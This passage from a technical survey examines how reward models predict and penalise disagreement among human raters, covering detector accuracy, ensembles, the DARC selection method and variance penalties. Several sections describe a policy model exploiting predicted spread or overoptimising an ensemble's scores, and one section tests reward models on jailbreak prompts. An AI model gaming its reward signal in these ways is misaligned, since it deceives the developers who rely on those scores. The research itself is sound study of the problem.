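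These scores may understate the detectors' performance because each pair has only three to five raters. Some pairs that would split a larger group show agreement by chance, and a detector's correct flags on them count as errors. Even a perfect predictor of the population's disagreement would therefore score below 1.

### What an AUROC of 0.65 means in use

An AUROC measures how well the scores rank pairs, but a developer also needs to know what share of flags will be correct. That depends on the threshold and on how common disagreement is. The following illustrative calculation assumes that 15% of pairs diverge substantially, as in HelpSteer2, and that the detection scores of diverging pairs and of all other pairs are normally distributed with equal variance.

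Under these assumptions, an AUROC of 0.648 means that the two distributions are only

$$\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.648) \approx 0.54$$

standard deviations apart. If the developer sets the threshold so that 10% of the other pairs are wrongly flagged, the share of diverging pairs above it is

$$1-\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-0.54\right) \approx 0.23$$

Out of 1,000 pairs, 150 are diverging, and the flag finds 34 of them. It also marks 85 of the other 850, so only 29% of flags are right. Other thresholds trade one kind of error for the other:

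| Other pairs wrongly flagged | Diverging pairs found | Flags per 1,000 pairs | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 63 | 32% |
| 10% | 23% | 119 | 29% |
| 30% | 51% | 331 | 23% |
| 50% | 70% | 531 | 20% |

Flagging pairs at random would be right 15% of the time, and at the 10% setting the detector is right roughly twice as often. But removing the flagged pairs only lowers the share of diverging pairs from 15% to 13%, or 116 of the 881 that remain. A developer who deleted the flagged pairs and treated the rest as agreed would be wrong about those 116.

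A smaller share of flags is correct for rarer kinds of dispute. If only 5% of pairs were diverging, the same detector and threshold would produce flags that were right 11% of the time. A much better detector, with an AUROC of 0.9, would find 70% of the diverging pairs in the original example, but 45% of its flags would still be wrong.

### The WildBench audit

Zhang and colleagues tried the prompt-level score on WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores models' answers to about 1,000 prompts from real conversations. They ran the five-way classifier on the answers of the five highest-ranked models and ranked the prompts by average predicted divisiveness. Then they read the top 5% (50 prompts), looking for two causes of disagreement.

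In 21 of the 50 prompts (42%), some answers complied and others refused. In 8 (16%), the request was unclear. The first share is surprisingly high, because most diverging pairs in human preference data concern length and style. In the researchers' earlier sample of 50 diverging pairs from HelpSteer2, on which the classifier was trained, only about 2 were about complying versus refusing. The detection score may explain some of the difference. One rater could plausibly give a refusal a 1 and another a 5, but few would give an answer a 1 for using headings.

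The three highest-ranked prompts show what the classifier picked up:

- A user posted a link to a photo and asked for the person's hair colour, clothes and height. Gemini 1.5 refused and explained why, and the benchmark's judge gave it a 7. GPT-4 Turbo refused in two short sentences and got a 3.
- A user asked for a "mature" fight scene between two characters from the *Resident Evil* games. GPT-4 Turbo wrote it and got an 8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined, offered to discuss the characters instead and got a 4.
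- A user linked to an image of an integral and asked for a solution by three methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image, solved an integral and got an 8. GPT-4 Turbo replied that it couldn't view images, asked for the expression in text and got a 3.

Only the second is clearly a dispute about values. In the third, the prompt only linked to an image of the integral, so the high-scoring answer may have solved an integral the model made up. Raters who checked the image would probably agree about that answer. A flag on this prompt is still useful as a warning that some raters will miss an error.

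The judge preferred the complying answer in every comply-or-refuse case. For six of the unclear prompts, one model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other answer in five of them. A model designed to refuse whenever anyone might consider compliance unsafe would therefore lose points on this benchmark for refusing. Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors examine prompts like these and remove them from general tests of capability.

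The three prompts with the lowest predicted divisiveness were about how governments could encourage walkable cities, how a student could tell a strict father that he hates his degree, and how mining engineering relates to renewable energy. Transport policy divides voters in many places, but the models gave similar, balanced lists of suggestions, so a classifier trained on helpfulness ratings had no basis for predicting disagreement over them. A low score means that raters would probably accept the answers these models gave, even if people disagree about the topic.

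The audit shows that the ranking can find prompts worth a developer's attention, but not how accurate the flags were. No raters voted on the WildBench answers, and the researchers didn't report the same analysis for a random sample of prompts, so the 42% has no baseline. At least 21 of the 50 prompts had neither of the two causes the researchers looked for. Raters might disagree about the answers to those prompts because of length or taste, or the flags might be mistakes.

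### When a wide prediction reflects ignorance

Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the predicted spread to represent only hidden context. In practice, it also includes the model's uncertainty from limited data.

Suppose lawyers agree on every answer in a set about contract clauses, giving half of them a unanimous 5 and the other half a unanimous 1. A reward model that lacks the legal knowledge to tell good answers from bad will fit these ratings best by predicting a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a 5 for every answer. The product $p_1 \times p_5$ is then 0.25, the same value the model should produce for a joke that half the raters score 1 and half score 5.

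More generally, for answers that a model can't tell apart, the best-fitting variance is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{predicted variance} = \text{average variance among raters of one answer} + \text{variance of average ratings between answers}$$

Only the first part of the predicted spread is rater disagreement. The second part is zero if the model can predict each answer's average rating, and it is larger for subjects where the model's knowledge is weaker.

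A developer who has several votes per answer can avoid much of this problem by training a model to predict the observed spread directly. Every contract clause in the example has an observed spread of zero, so a model trained on those spreads would predict zero even if it couldn't predict which clauses were good. This method doesn't work with single votes, because one vote has no spread. That is one reason to collect a few votes each on fewer answers, at least when the goal is to flag disputes.

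### Ensembles of reward models

Instead of using several raters, a developer may be tempted to train several reward models separately and use their disagreement to predict human disagreement.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs, with the same settings and number of passes through the data. All ten models then scored one answer to the question of who created Superman. The answer correctly credited Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and raters seem unlikely to disagree about it, but the ten scores varied widely. Banerjee and Gopalan attribute such variation to small datasets and randomness in training, and they treat it as uncertainty about the reward, not as a sign that people disagree.

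Separately trained Bradley-Terry models, like models of individual raters, can settle on different zero points. Some of the variation in their raw scores may therefore not reflect uncertainty, so a developer should compare the gaps between each model's scores instead.

The models in an ensemble can also agree on a prompt that divides people. If raters split evenly over the religious joke, and ten models each learn from plenty of similar votes, all ten will give the two answers about equal scores. More data would bring the models' scores closer together without making the raters any less divided.

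Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement within an ensemble does measure. In their analysis, each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose there are $J$ judges, that each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. If any fixed bias on a prompt is the same for every judge, the expected disagreement and the variance of the error in their average score are

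$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

With ten judges whose errors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the expected disagreement is 0.90 and the error in the average score has a variance of 0.10. If the correlation is 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.09 and the variance of the error rises to 0.91. Judges therefore look most reliable when they share the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab also prove that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions, because the judges' scores would be the same if the error were part of the answer's true quality.

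The analysis assumes that every answer has one true quality, so it leaves out rater disagreement. The spread within an ensemble measures how much the models' errors differ. It might correlate with human disagreement if people and models find the same answers hard to judge, but a developer would have to check that against real votes.

Even when each ensemble member learns from a different rater or group, the ensemble's spread combines real differences between them with the same training noise that affected the Superman answer.

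### Sensitivity to rewording

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about choosing among sampled answers, which requires an estimate of disagreement. It gets this estimate from a single reward model by rewording an answer several times while keeping its style, scoring each version and taking the standard deviation of the scores. By default it uses eight rewordings, which added about 2% to the time needed to produce an answer.

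Unlike most proposals of this kind, this one comes with a test against human ratings. Zou and colleagues had several people rate the same answers and compared the spread of their ratings with the reward model's sensitivity to rewording. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean that both measures put the answers in the same order. Long answers and high-scoring answers might score higher on both measures, so the researchers also controlled for length and average reward, which lowered the correlation to 0.41. Of the 100 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement, 64 were also among the 100 on which people disagreed most, compared with the 20 expected by chance.

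At face value, these results are far better than those of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on actual disagreement. An overlap of 64% in the top fifth means finding 64% of the disputed prompts while wrongly flagging 9% of the others. In the earlier illustration, the five-way classifier would find about 23% at a similar false-flag rate.

The two studies set different tasks, though. One task concerned how much ratings of a single answer vary, and the other whether raters strongly preferred opposite answers in a pair. Strict and lenient raters create spread in the first task but not necessarily in the second. The 0.65 also warrants caution. It sits near the top of its 95% interval, which runs from 0.42 to 0.70. Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.31, which is lower than usual for a rank correlation of 0.65. Comparing both methods on the same votes would be more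 informative than either result alone.

The method may work because many human disputes concern style, and a reward model whose score jumps when the wording changes may be reacting to the features that people disagree about. This would also explain why the method fails on cases like the religious joke. Half of the raters object to the joke's subject, so rewording it wouldn't change their minds and probably wouldn't change the reward model's score.

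Zou and colleagues report both false alarms and misses. Some false alarms came from answers where the reward model was sensitive to surface wording but people were not. In those cases, the score measures a flaw in the reward model, which is a form of model uncertainty. Some misses involved disputes over whether an answer was valid or complete. They describe the method as a way to decide which cases people should check first, and don't claim that it estimates how much people disagree.

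They also tried rewordings that evened out length, formatting or apologetic phrasing. The default rewordings keep an answer's style, including any stylistic feature that inflates its score, so they can miss this kind of error in the reward model.

### Asking a language model to predict the split

A developer can also describe the raters to a language model and ask how they would vote. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, tested this on three collections of English texts that several people had labelled for hate speech, offensive language or abuse. Annotators had agreed unanimously on 69%, 42% and 86% of the texts, respectively. The researchers asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for the majority label, a list of individual votes or the share of annotators who would choose each label.

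The models could give usable predictions from instructions alone. Adding examples often made the predictions miss part of the range of human judgments, even when the researchers chose examples that were similar to the text, had divided annotators, or both. Telling a model to consider several perspectives helped it predict the majority label, but it still reproduced the individual votes poorly. The models were small and answered yes-or-no questions about short texts and conversations, so the results are little evidence of how well a larger model would predict disputes over long chat answers.

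This approach makes it especially easy to confuse two kinds of probability. If a model gives a post a 70% chance of being hateful, it may mean that 70% of people would call it hateful, or that the model is 70% sure of the right label. When the models in this study returned plain labels, Muscato and colleagues used their label probabilities as the predicted distribution of human opinion, which treats a model's confidence as a forecast of votes. Padmakumar and colleagues sampled the same model ten times to imitate a group of raters, and this has the same weakness. It is better to ask explicitly for the share of annotators who would choose each label, but we can only know whether the model has answered that question by comparing its predictions with real vote shares.

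### Choosing a threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed share of the data, such as the top 5% in the WildBench audit or the top 20% in *DARC*. It gives the developer a predictable amount of work and only requires the predictions to rank the prompts. But it flags the same share of any dataset, however much people agree. In one analysis, Zou and colleagues collected five ratings from 0 to 10 for each of five answers to a prompt, and measured disagreement on the prompt by the standard deviation for the answer with the most varied ratings. The cutoff for the top 20% of prompts was only about 1 point on both benchmarks, so many prompts above it would hardly count as contested.

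An absolute threshold avoids this problem if a given score means the same thing on every prompt. The five-way classifier's ratings meet this condition better than the scores of a model trained only on which answer won.

A developer can also set the threshold by costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged pair is really diverging, $B$ the benefit of handling a diverging pair properly, and $C$ the cost of treating an ordinary pair as if it were disputed. Flagging is worthwhile when

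$$p\,B > (1-p)\,C$$

If $B$ and $C$ are equal, the developer should flag only pairs that are more likely than not to be diverging. In the illustration with an AUROC of 0.648, only about 4 pairs in 10,000 would qualify. If $C$ is a quarter of $B$, the developer should flag about 21% of pairs, and if it is a tenth, about 80%. A weak detector is therefore useful only over a narrow range of $C/B$. Above that range it flags almost nothing, and below it the developer might as well treat every pair as disputed.

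A weak flag is good enough for choosing which pairs get more votes, because a false alarm wastes only a few labels. In the example with 119 flags per 1,000 pairs, collecting four votes on each flagged pair takes 476 votes, instead of 4,000 for all the pairs. This would confirm about 34 diverging pairs and miss the other 116, whereas 119 pairs chosen at random would include about 18 diverging pairs.

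### Unfamiliar prompts and a changing policy model

The AUROC results come from test pairs drawn from the same dataset as the training pairs, but a deployed model will receive prompts that differ from those in the dataset. HelpSteer2's raters were all based in the United States, and nearly all its prompts came from ChatGPT users, so a classifier trained on it has learned how US-based raters react to the kinds of requests ChatGPT users make.

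WildBench already contains prompts that may be unfamiliar to the classifier. One in the top 5% was a block of trading code followed by an instruction in Chinese. GPT-4o replied in English and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Chinese. A high predicted spread on this prompt might reflect real uncertainty about which language the user wanted, or the classifier might have had little basis for predicting ratings of a Chinese answer. A low predicted spread on unfamiliar material is no more reliable, since a network can make confident but wrong predictions about subjects with no disputes in its training data. Before relying on flags in a new language, subject or group of users, a developer needs several votes on each prompt in a sample from it.

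The policy model's answers also change during fine-tuning, and the flags depend on them. A prompt may score high because the models that answered it refused, and some raters hate refusals. If the policy model learns to comply, the old score no longer describes how raters will react to its answers, though the request itself may be as contested as ever. A developer who computes prompt scores before training should therefore recompute them during training with answers from the current model.

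Optimisation can make the flags worse as well as out of date. Afrin and Shihab show that when a developer picks the best of $K$ answers by an ensemble's average score, the expected amount by which that score exceeds the answer's true quality is at most

$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

Here $\bar b$ is the judges' average bias on the prompt, and $v$ limits how widely their average error varies between answers. Going from 16 candidates to 256 increases the second term by 41%. This growth comes from errors that averaging doesn't remove, including those the judges share, so disagreement among the judges may not reveal it.

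Predicted spread can be exploited in the same way. If training rewards the policy model for answers with a low predicted spread, it will tend to produce answers whose spread the reward model underestimates. Those answers will not be flagged, so votes collected only on flagged items will never reveal them. A developer can check for this by regularly collecting several votes on a random sample of the current model's answers, flagged or not. The sample has to be fairly large, because with 200 pairs, of which about 30 would be diverging, an AUROC near 0.65 would still have a margin of error of about ±0.11.

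## Penalising answers that divide raters

Without flagging any prompts, a developer can subtract a penalty from each answer's score, making the penalty larger when the predicted spread of ratings is wider. In best-of-N selection, such a penalty has raised people's ratings of the chosen answers, though the improvement probably has only partly to do with disagreement. There is much less evidence about its effect in training.

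### Three penalties

The simplest penalised score is the mean minus a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation:

$$\mu - k\sigma$$

Suppose four raters give answer A ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1, and all four give answer B a 3.5. A has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.73, while B has a mean of 3.5 and no spread. Without a penalty, A ranks higher. Subtracting $k$ standard deviations from each mean lowers A's score to $4 - 1.73k$ and leaves B's at 3.5, so B ranks higher when $k$ exceeds about 0.29.

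A developer can also score an answer by a low quantile of its ratings, which is the value that only a small share $q$ of them fall below. The 0.1 quantile is 1 for A, because a quarter of its raters gave it a 1, and 3.5 for B. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the quantile is

$$\mu + \Phi^{-1}(q)\,\sigma$$

For any $q$ below 0.5, the $q$ quantile is again the mean minus $k$ standard deviations. The 0.1 quantile gives a $k$ of 1.28, and the 0.01 quantile gives 2.33. The switch from A to B happens at a $k$ of 0.29, which is the 0.39 quantile, so even a mild penalty puts A below B.

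The entropic value gives low ratings extra weight by way of an exponential:

$$V_\eta = -\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta R}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the rating from a randomly chosen rater, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $V_\eta$ is close to the mean when $\eta$ is near zero and approaches the lowest rating as $\eta$ grows. A's value is 3.84 at $\eta = 0.1$ and 2.33 at $\eta = 1$. It drops below B's 3.5 when $\eta$ exceeds about 0.29, which matches the earlier threshold only by coincidence. If the ratings are normally distributed, the entropic value is $\mu - \eta\sigma^2/2$, which penalises the variance.

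Zou and colleagues show that the entropic value is also the lowest value that reweighting the raters can produce, once a penalty is added to the average for moving away from the real proportions. For A at $\eta = 1$, the worst reweighting raises the weight of the rater who voted 1 from 25% to 95%. The average falls to 1.21, and adding the penalty of 1.12 gives 2.33. A developer might want to guard against such reweighting because raters rarely represent users well, and one unhappy rater in four could stand for a larger share of the public. But 95% is an extreme reweighting, so $\eta = 1$ is a strong setting on a five-point scale.

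Another reason to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, besides protecting unhappy raters, is that the average of a divisive answer is harder to estimate from a few ratings, as Zou and colleagues point out. A's mean of 4 has a standard error of 1, so someone who cares only about the average should hesitate to choose it over B. With 400 ratings in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.09, and A would clearly be better on average. Unlike a penalty for disagreement, a penalty for uncertainty should therefore shrink as ratings accumulate.

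### Where the penalty enters

In best-of-N selection, the developer ranks the candidates by the penalised score instead of the mean. With only A and B to choose from, the method switches abruptly from always returning A when $k$ is 0.28 to always returning B when $k$ is 0.30.

In reinforcement learning, the penalised score replaces the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(x,y) - k\,\sigma(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right)$$

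The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, so the penalty has a gradual effect. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.25 and the starting model gives only A and B, equally often. Fine-tuning would make the model choose A 88% of the time without a penalty and 19% of the time with $k = 0.5$.

The choice of penalty matters more if the reward model learned only from which answer won, because the scale of its outputs can then differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect best-of-N selection with $\mu - k\sigma$, because every candidate's score changes by the same factor. In reinforcement learning, a larger factor has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$, so the policy model would move further on some prompts for no good reason. With the entropic value, the scale can change which answer wins even in best-of-N selection,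 because doubling the scale doubles $\mu$ but quadruples $\sigma^2$. The entropic value therefore requires scores on a meaningful scale, such as ratings.

### Harmful answers and the 0.01 quantile

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a low quantile on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The prompts came from *Jailbroken* (2023) by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, which showed that many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Each prompt had one safe answer and one harmful answer. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher and, on ordinary prompts, how often its scores matched raters' choices of the more helpful of two answers.

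| Reward model and score | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

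One prompt was a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal, but also a larger standard deviation. The harmful answer therefore had a lower 0.01 quantile, so scoring by that quantile favoured the refusal.

Using the quantile reduced the categorical model's preference for harmful answers by more than half without reducing its helpfulness accuracy. Part of that drop only offset a worse starting point, because both distributional models initially preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. Compared with the standard model trained on the same data, the penalised categorical model preferred the harmful answer 11.7 percentage points less often and was 2.0 points less accurate on helpfulness. For the penalised mean-and-variance model, the differences were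 4.8 and 1.8 points. The categorical model may have done better because it can represent an answer that scores high by one criterion and low by the other, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

These results are only indirect evidence about rater disagreement. The hidden context was the labelling criterion rather than the rater, and GPT-3.5's relabelling had created part of the conflict. Two fixed criteria, each governing half the labels, probably produce a more regular pattern than many people with different tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues also only had reward models rank existing answers. They didn't train a policy model, so the results don't show what one would write if it were rewarded by the quantile.

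The formula doesn't inherently favour caution, either. The penalty prevented harmful choices here because the lowest ratings for harmful answers tended to be lower than those for the alternatives. If half the raters would rate a refusal 1 and all would rate a compliant answer at least 3, the penalty would favour compliance.

### Choosing among finished answers

DARC, the selection method that Zou and colleagues propose, applies penalties to a pool of finished answers, sixteen by default. It doesn't retrain the policy model, so it can't produce an answer that isn't in the pool. If all sixteen answers are jokes that would offend half the raters, it still returns one of them. Without several human ratings per answer, it uses the reward model's sensitivity to rewording as its estimate of spread. It comes in three versions:

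- The basic rule picks the answer with the highest entropic value, with $\eta$ set to 1.
- DARC-τ puts a cap on the risk premium, which is the mean minus the entropic value. For answer A above, the premium is 1.67. By default, the cap admits the quarter of the candidates with the smallest premiums, and the rule picks the one with the highest mean.
- DARC-ε finds the highest entropic value in the pool, keeps every answer within 0.25 of it, and returns the one with the smallest standard deviation.

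DARC-τ's default cap is set relative to the pool, so it discards about three quarters of the candidates even if raters would agree on all of them. DARC-ε has a more useful guarantee, since it never gives up more than 0.25 points of entropic value to reduce spread.

Zou and colleagues had people rate the chosen answers to prompts from MT-Bench on a scale from 0 to 10. These ratings were not used to choose the answers. The last column shows the average rating for the 10% of prompts where each method did worst.

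| Method | Average rating | Average spread | Worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best-of-N | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| Best-of-N from a random subset | 7.79 | 0.63 | 7.12 |
| DARC, basic rule | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| Robust DPO model, ordinary best-of-N | 8.17 | 0.69 | 7.20 |
| Robust DPO model, DARC-ε | 8.15 | 0.58 | 7.60 |

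DARC-ε raised the average from 7.56 to 8.08 and lowered the spread from 0.67 to 0.55. Its advantage over ordinary best-of-N selection grew with disagreement. The next table divides the prompts into five groups of 100 by how much people had disagreed about the answer that ordinary selection chose.

| Disagreement about the ordinary choice | Average gain from DARC-ε | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
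| Lowest fifth | 0.13 | 11 | 80 | 9 |
| Second | 0.24 | 17 | 71 | 12 |
| Third | 0.45 | 34 | 55 | 11 |
| Fourth | 0.76 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Highest fifth | 1.04 | 51 | 45 | 4 |

A developer would want this pattern, because the penalty changes little where people agree and helps most where they don't. But it is strange that the average rose, since a rule that trades average quality for less spread should lower it. In Zou and colleagues' automated tests, the reward model did score DARC-ε's choices slightly lower than those of ordinary selection, on both benchmarks and with both language models they tried. If people nevertheless preferred DARC-ε's choices, the scores that guided ordinary selection must have overrated some of the answers it picked. The penalty then helped by correcting a mistake about quality, which is different from sparing a minority an answer that the majority likes.

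Results for the random-subset method support this reading. It draws a random subset of the candidates and returns the one with the highest reward-model score, without considering spread. It still raised the average rating by 0.23 points, almost half of DARC-ε's gain, apparently only because it optimises the reward model less aggressively. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, it reduced the spread from 1.00 to 0.87, while DARC-ε reduced it to 0.65. The results for robust DPO, a version of DPO that allows for mislabelled pairs, also support it. That model's answers already had a high average rating, which DARC-ε left almost unchanged, but the spread still fell from 0.69 to 0.58. The penalty therefore seems to reduce disagreement, while its effect on average quality depends on how good the original selection was.

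The examples in the paper also look like corrections. In one, a user asked which of two formulas gives the transpose of a product of two matrices. Ordinary selection returned a correct but long-winded answer that got ratings of 3, 8, 6, 7 and 6. DARC-ε returned a shorter one that got 7, 7, 8, 8 and 7. The second answer's ratings are less spread out, but their average is also higher (7.4 against 6.0), so a developer who knew both averages could have chosen it without a penalty. The same is true of the other two cases that Zou and colleagues describe in detail. None of the three resembles the choice between answers A and B, where the divisive answer has the higher average and penalising it means accepting a lower average rating.

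The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, also based on human ratings, DARC-ε gained an average of only 0.13 points over all prompts, instead of 0.52, and 0.35 points on the most divisive fifth. Yet DARC-ε did better on 259 prompts in that comparison, compared with 155 in the table above. These figures are hard to reconcile, but they all favour the penalty.

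### Penalties inside reinforcement learning

The closest experiments on training with a variance penalty use variance from sources other than rater disagreement. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) penalise variance across objectives such as correctness and formatting. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) penalises variance in the reward model's own estimates, which is model uncertainty. It found that fine-tuning with this penalty consistently led to lower risk than ordinary fine-tuning.

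One of its results should carry over to rater disagreement. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model with rewards from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the benefit shrank as the variances of different answers became more alike, because a penalty based on standard deviation changes nothing if it subtracts the same amount from every answer. A penalty on spread can therefore help only if the reward model can predict which answers to a prompt are more divisive than others, and ordinary preference votes contain little information about that.

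Fang and colleagues come closer to testing rater disagreement, because they trained their reward models on split votes. But their finding that lower quantiles lead to better choices comes from best-of-N selection, not training, and AI systems supplied both the anchor labels and the final scores.

A convincing experiment would train two policy models on the same individual ratings, one with a penalty and one without, and have several new raters judge each answer. It would also need a third model, trained without the penalty but kept closer to the starting model. Without this third model, an improvement might come only from optimising the reward less aggressively, as with the random subsets.

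### When a higher rating lowers the score

Suppose answer C gets ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 5, and answer D gets a 3 from everyone. Nobody rates C below D and one rater likes it much more, so it is hard to see why a developer would choose D. But C has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so it scores below D once $k$ exceeds about 0.58, which is a fairly mild penalty. At $k = 2.33$, which corresponds to the 0.01 quantile of a normal distribution, C scores 1.49, lower than any rating it received.

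The standard deviation counts unusually high ratings as well as unusually low ones, so an enthusiastic rater can add as much to an answer's penalty as a hostile one. The entropic value avoids this because raising any rating makes that rater's term $e^{-\eta R}$ smaller and the value larger. Answer C's entropic value is 3.24 at $\eta = 1$, and it stays above answer D's 3 however large $\eta$ becomes. A low quantile taken directly from the ratings gives both answers a 3, which doesn't penalise C but ranks it no higher than D.

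Both protections depend on the full distribution of ratings. A mean-and-variance model must treat C's ratings as a bell curve, which implies some very low ratings that nobody gave. The entropic value is then $3.5 - 0.375\eta$, and C scores below D once $\eta$ exceeds 1.33. The five-way classifier avoids this because it can put all the probability on 3 and 5.

DARC-ε brings the problem back even with the full distribution. On these ratings, its default settings would keep every answer with an entropic value of at least $3.24 - 0.25 = 2.99$. D has a value of 3, so it would be kept and then selected because its ratings have no spread.

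A developer can also penalise only the ratings that fall below a fixed floor $t$:

$$\mu - k\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; t - R)\right]$$

With a floor of 3, C and D have no penalty, so C wins. Answer A from the first example has one rating that is 2 points below the floor, which makes an average shortfall of 0.5. It still loses to B, but only when $k$ exceeds 1. The floor has to be fixed in advance. If the developer measured shortfalls from each answer's own mean, C's single 5 would raise the mean and leave the three 3s below it. Even a fixed floor penalises an answer when a strict rater gives it their usual 2, so it works best when raters use the scale in similar ways.

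### Bland answers

Penalising spread in ratings could make a policy model bland, because raters find less to reject in an answer that commits to little. Zou and colleagues describe a case that shows both the appeal and the danger of such a penalty. A user asked whether the ATF, the US agency that enforces federal gun laws, is in itself a violation against the American people. Ordinary selection returned an essay arguing that the agency is unconstitutional, which five raters scored 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC-ε returned a calmer account of the agency's legal basis, which scored 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7.

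The second answer isn't neutral, though most people would probably call it an improvement. It presents the agency as lawful and cites a mainstream legal consensus, and five raters who were gun-rights activists might have rejected it. One rater praised it as "exactly how we want the model to handle sensitive political queries", which sounds like someone applying a company's guidelines. The penalty selects the answer that a particular group of raters will tolerate, and whether that answer is fair depends on who the raters are.

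Ratings of single answers may also miss blandness, because a cautious overview of one political question can be useful even if a chatbot that answers every question that way is not. A developer would need to compare answers across many prompts to notice the blandness.

The harm done by a bland answer depends on what raters disagree about. If they disagree about how long advice about a necklace should be, a medium-length answer does almost no harm. But if they disagree about a poem in the style of "Jabberwocky", an inoffensive version might not please any of them.

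Applying the penalty only to flagged prompts limits the damage, but a weak detector will often flag the wrong ones. In the earlier illustration with 119 flags per 1,000 pairs, 88% of pairs would avoid the penalty, but 71% of the flags would be false alarms. These may not do much harm, since DARC-ε slightly raised average ratings even on the prompts where people agreed most. However, the penalty would still apply to contested prompts, where the incentive to give a bland answer is strongest. Limiting the penalty to low ratings helps more with creative work, because it would not penalise a poem that half the raters love and the other half find acceptable.

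### Vetoes and unmet needs

A strong penalty for disagreement lets a small group of raters veto an answer that most raters prefer. Suppose most raters give an answer a 5, a small group gives it a 1, and everyone gives the rival answer a 4.5. The table shows how large the small group must be for the rival to win.

| Score | Share of raters needed |
|---|---|
| Mean | 12.5% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.3% |
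| Entropic value, $\eta = 1$ | 1.2% |
| 0.01 quantile of the ratings | 1% |

Sometimes a developer wants a small group of raters to be able to veto an answer, for instance when the answer would put them in danger. But the same rule would let a small group opposed to vaccination lower the score of accurate medical advice, because the formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

The penalty also rewards exaggeration. If a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3 gives it a 1, the scores change from 5, 5, 5, 3 to 5, 5, 5, 1. The mean drops by 0.5, but the mean minus one standard deviation drops by 1.37.

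Datasets with three to five ratings per answer can't directly show what one rater in a hundred thinks. A predicted 0.01 quantile relies on what the model has learned from other answers and, in a mean-and-variance model, on the assumption that ratings are normally distributed. A milder setting such as the 0.1 quantile is easier to justify from the data, and it prevents groups smaller than a tenth of raters from vetoing an answer. Restricting the penalty to low ratings doesn't prevent small groups from vetoing answers, because they do so by giving low ratings. Restricting it to flagged prompts reduces the number of topics on which a small group can veto answers, and makes it practical for a person to review them.

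A penalty can also remove answers that a minority needs. In the Pell Grant example, including the information lowered utility by 1 unit for most users and raised it by 10 for the rest, yet an answer without it would score higher once $k$ exceeded about 0.27. Limiting the penalty to flagged prompts wouldn't change this, since people really do disagree about this answer. The information would stay in if the developer penalised only ratings below a floor, set low enough that mild annoyance didn't count.

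The same minority could in principle benefit from the penalty by giving a low rating to an answer that leaves out information it needs. That answer would then divide raters and be penalised too. But raters can only mark down an omission they know about, so they would have to see the answers with and without the information, and the developer would have to recruit some of the people who need it.

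## Dropping or down-weighting contested comparisons in training

An alternative to penalising divisive answers is to limit how much contested comparisons influence the policy model. A developer can delete a flagged pair, reduce its weight in the loss, or, in reinforcement learning, replace a flagged answer's reward with the average for its group. Several recent experiments report better benchmark scores from these methods, but they measured disagreement from actual votes or AI judges' scores. Nobody has yet shown that predicted disagreement works as well for choosing what to leave out.

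### Deleting a pair or shrinking its weight

To down-weight a pair in DPO, the developer multiplies its loss by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$-w\,\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

A weight of 0 removes the pair from training. A weight of 0.5 halves the pair's contribution to the loss but still trains the model towards the labelled answer, whereas a soft label of 0.5 favours neither answer. Down-weighting makes sense if the label may be wrong. If raters really are evenly split, neither deleting the pair nor down-weighting it teaches the model about that split.

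### Replacing a reward with the group average

In group-based reinforcement learning, of which GRPO is the best-known version, the policy model writes several answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answer $i$ has the advantage

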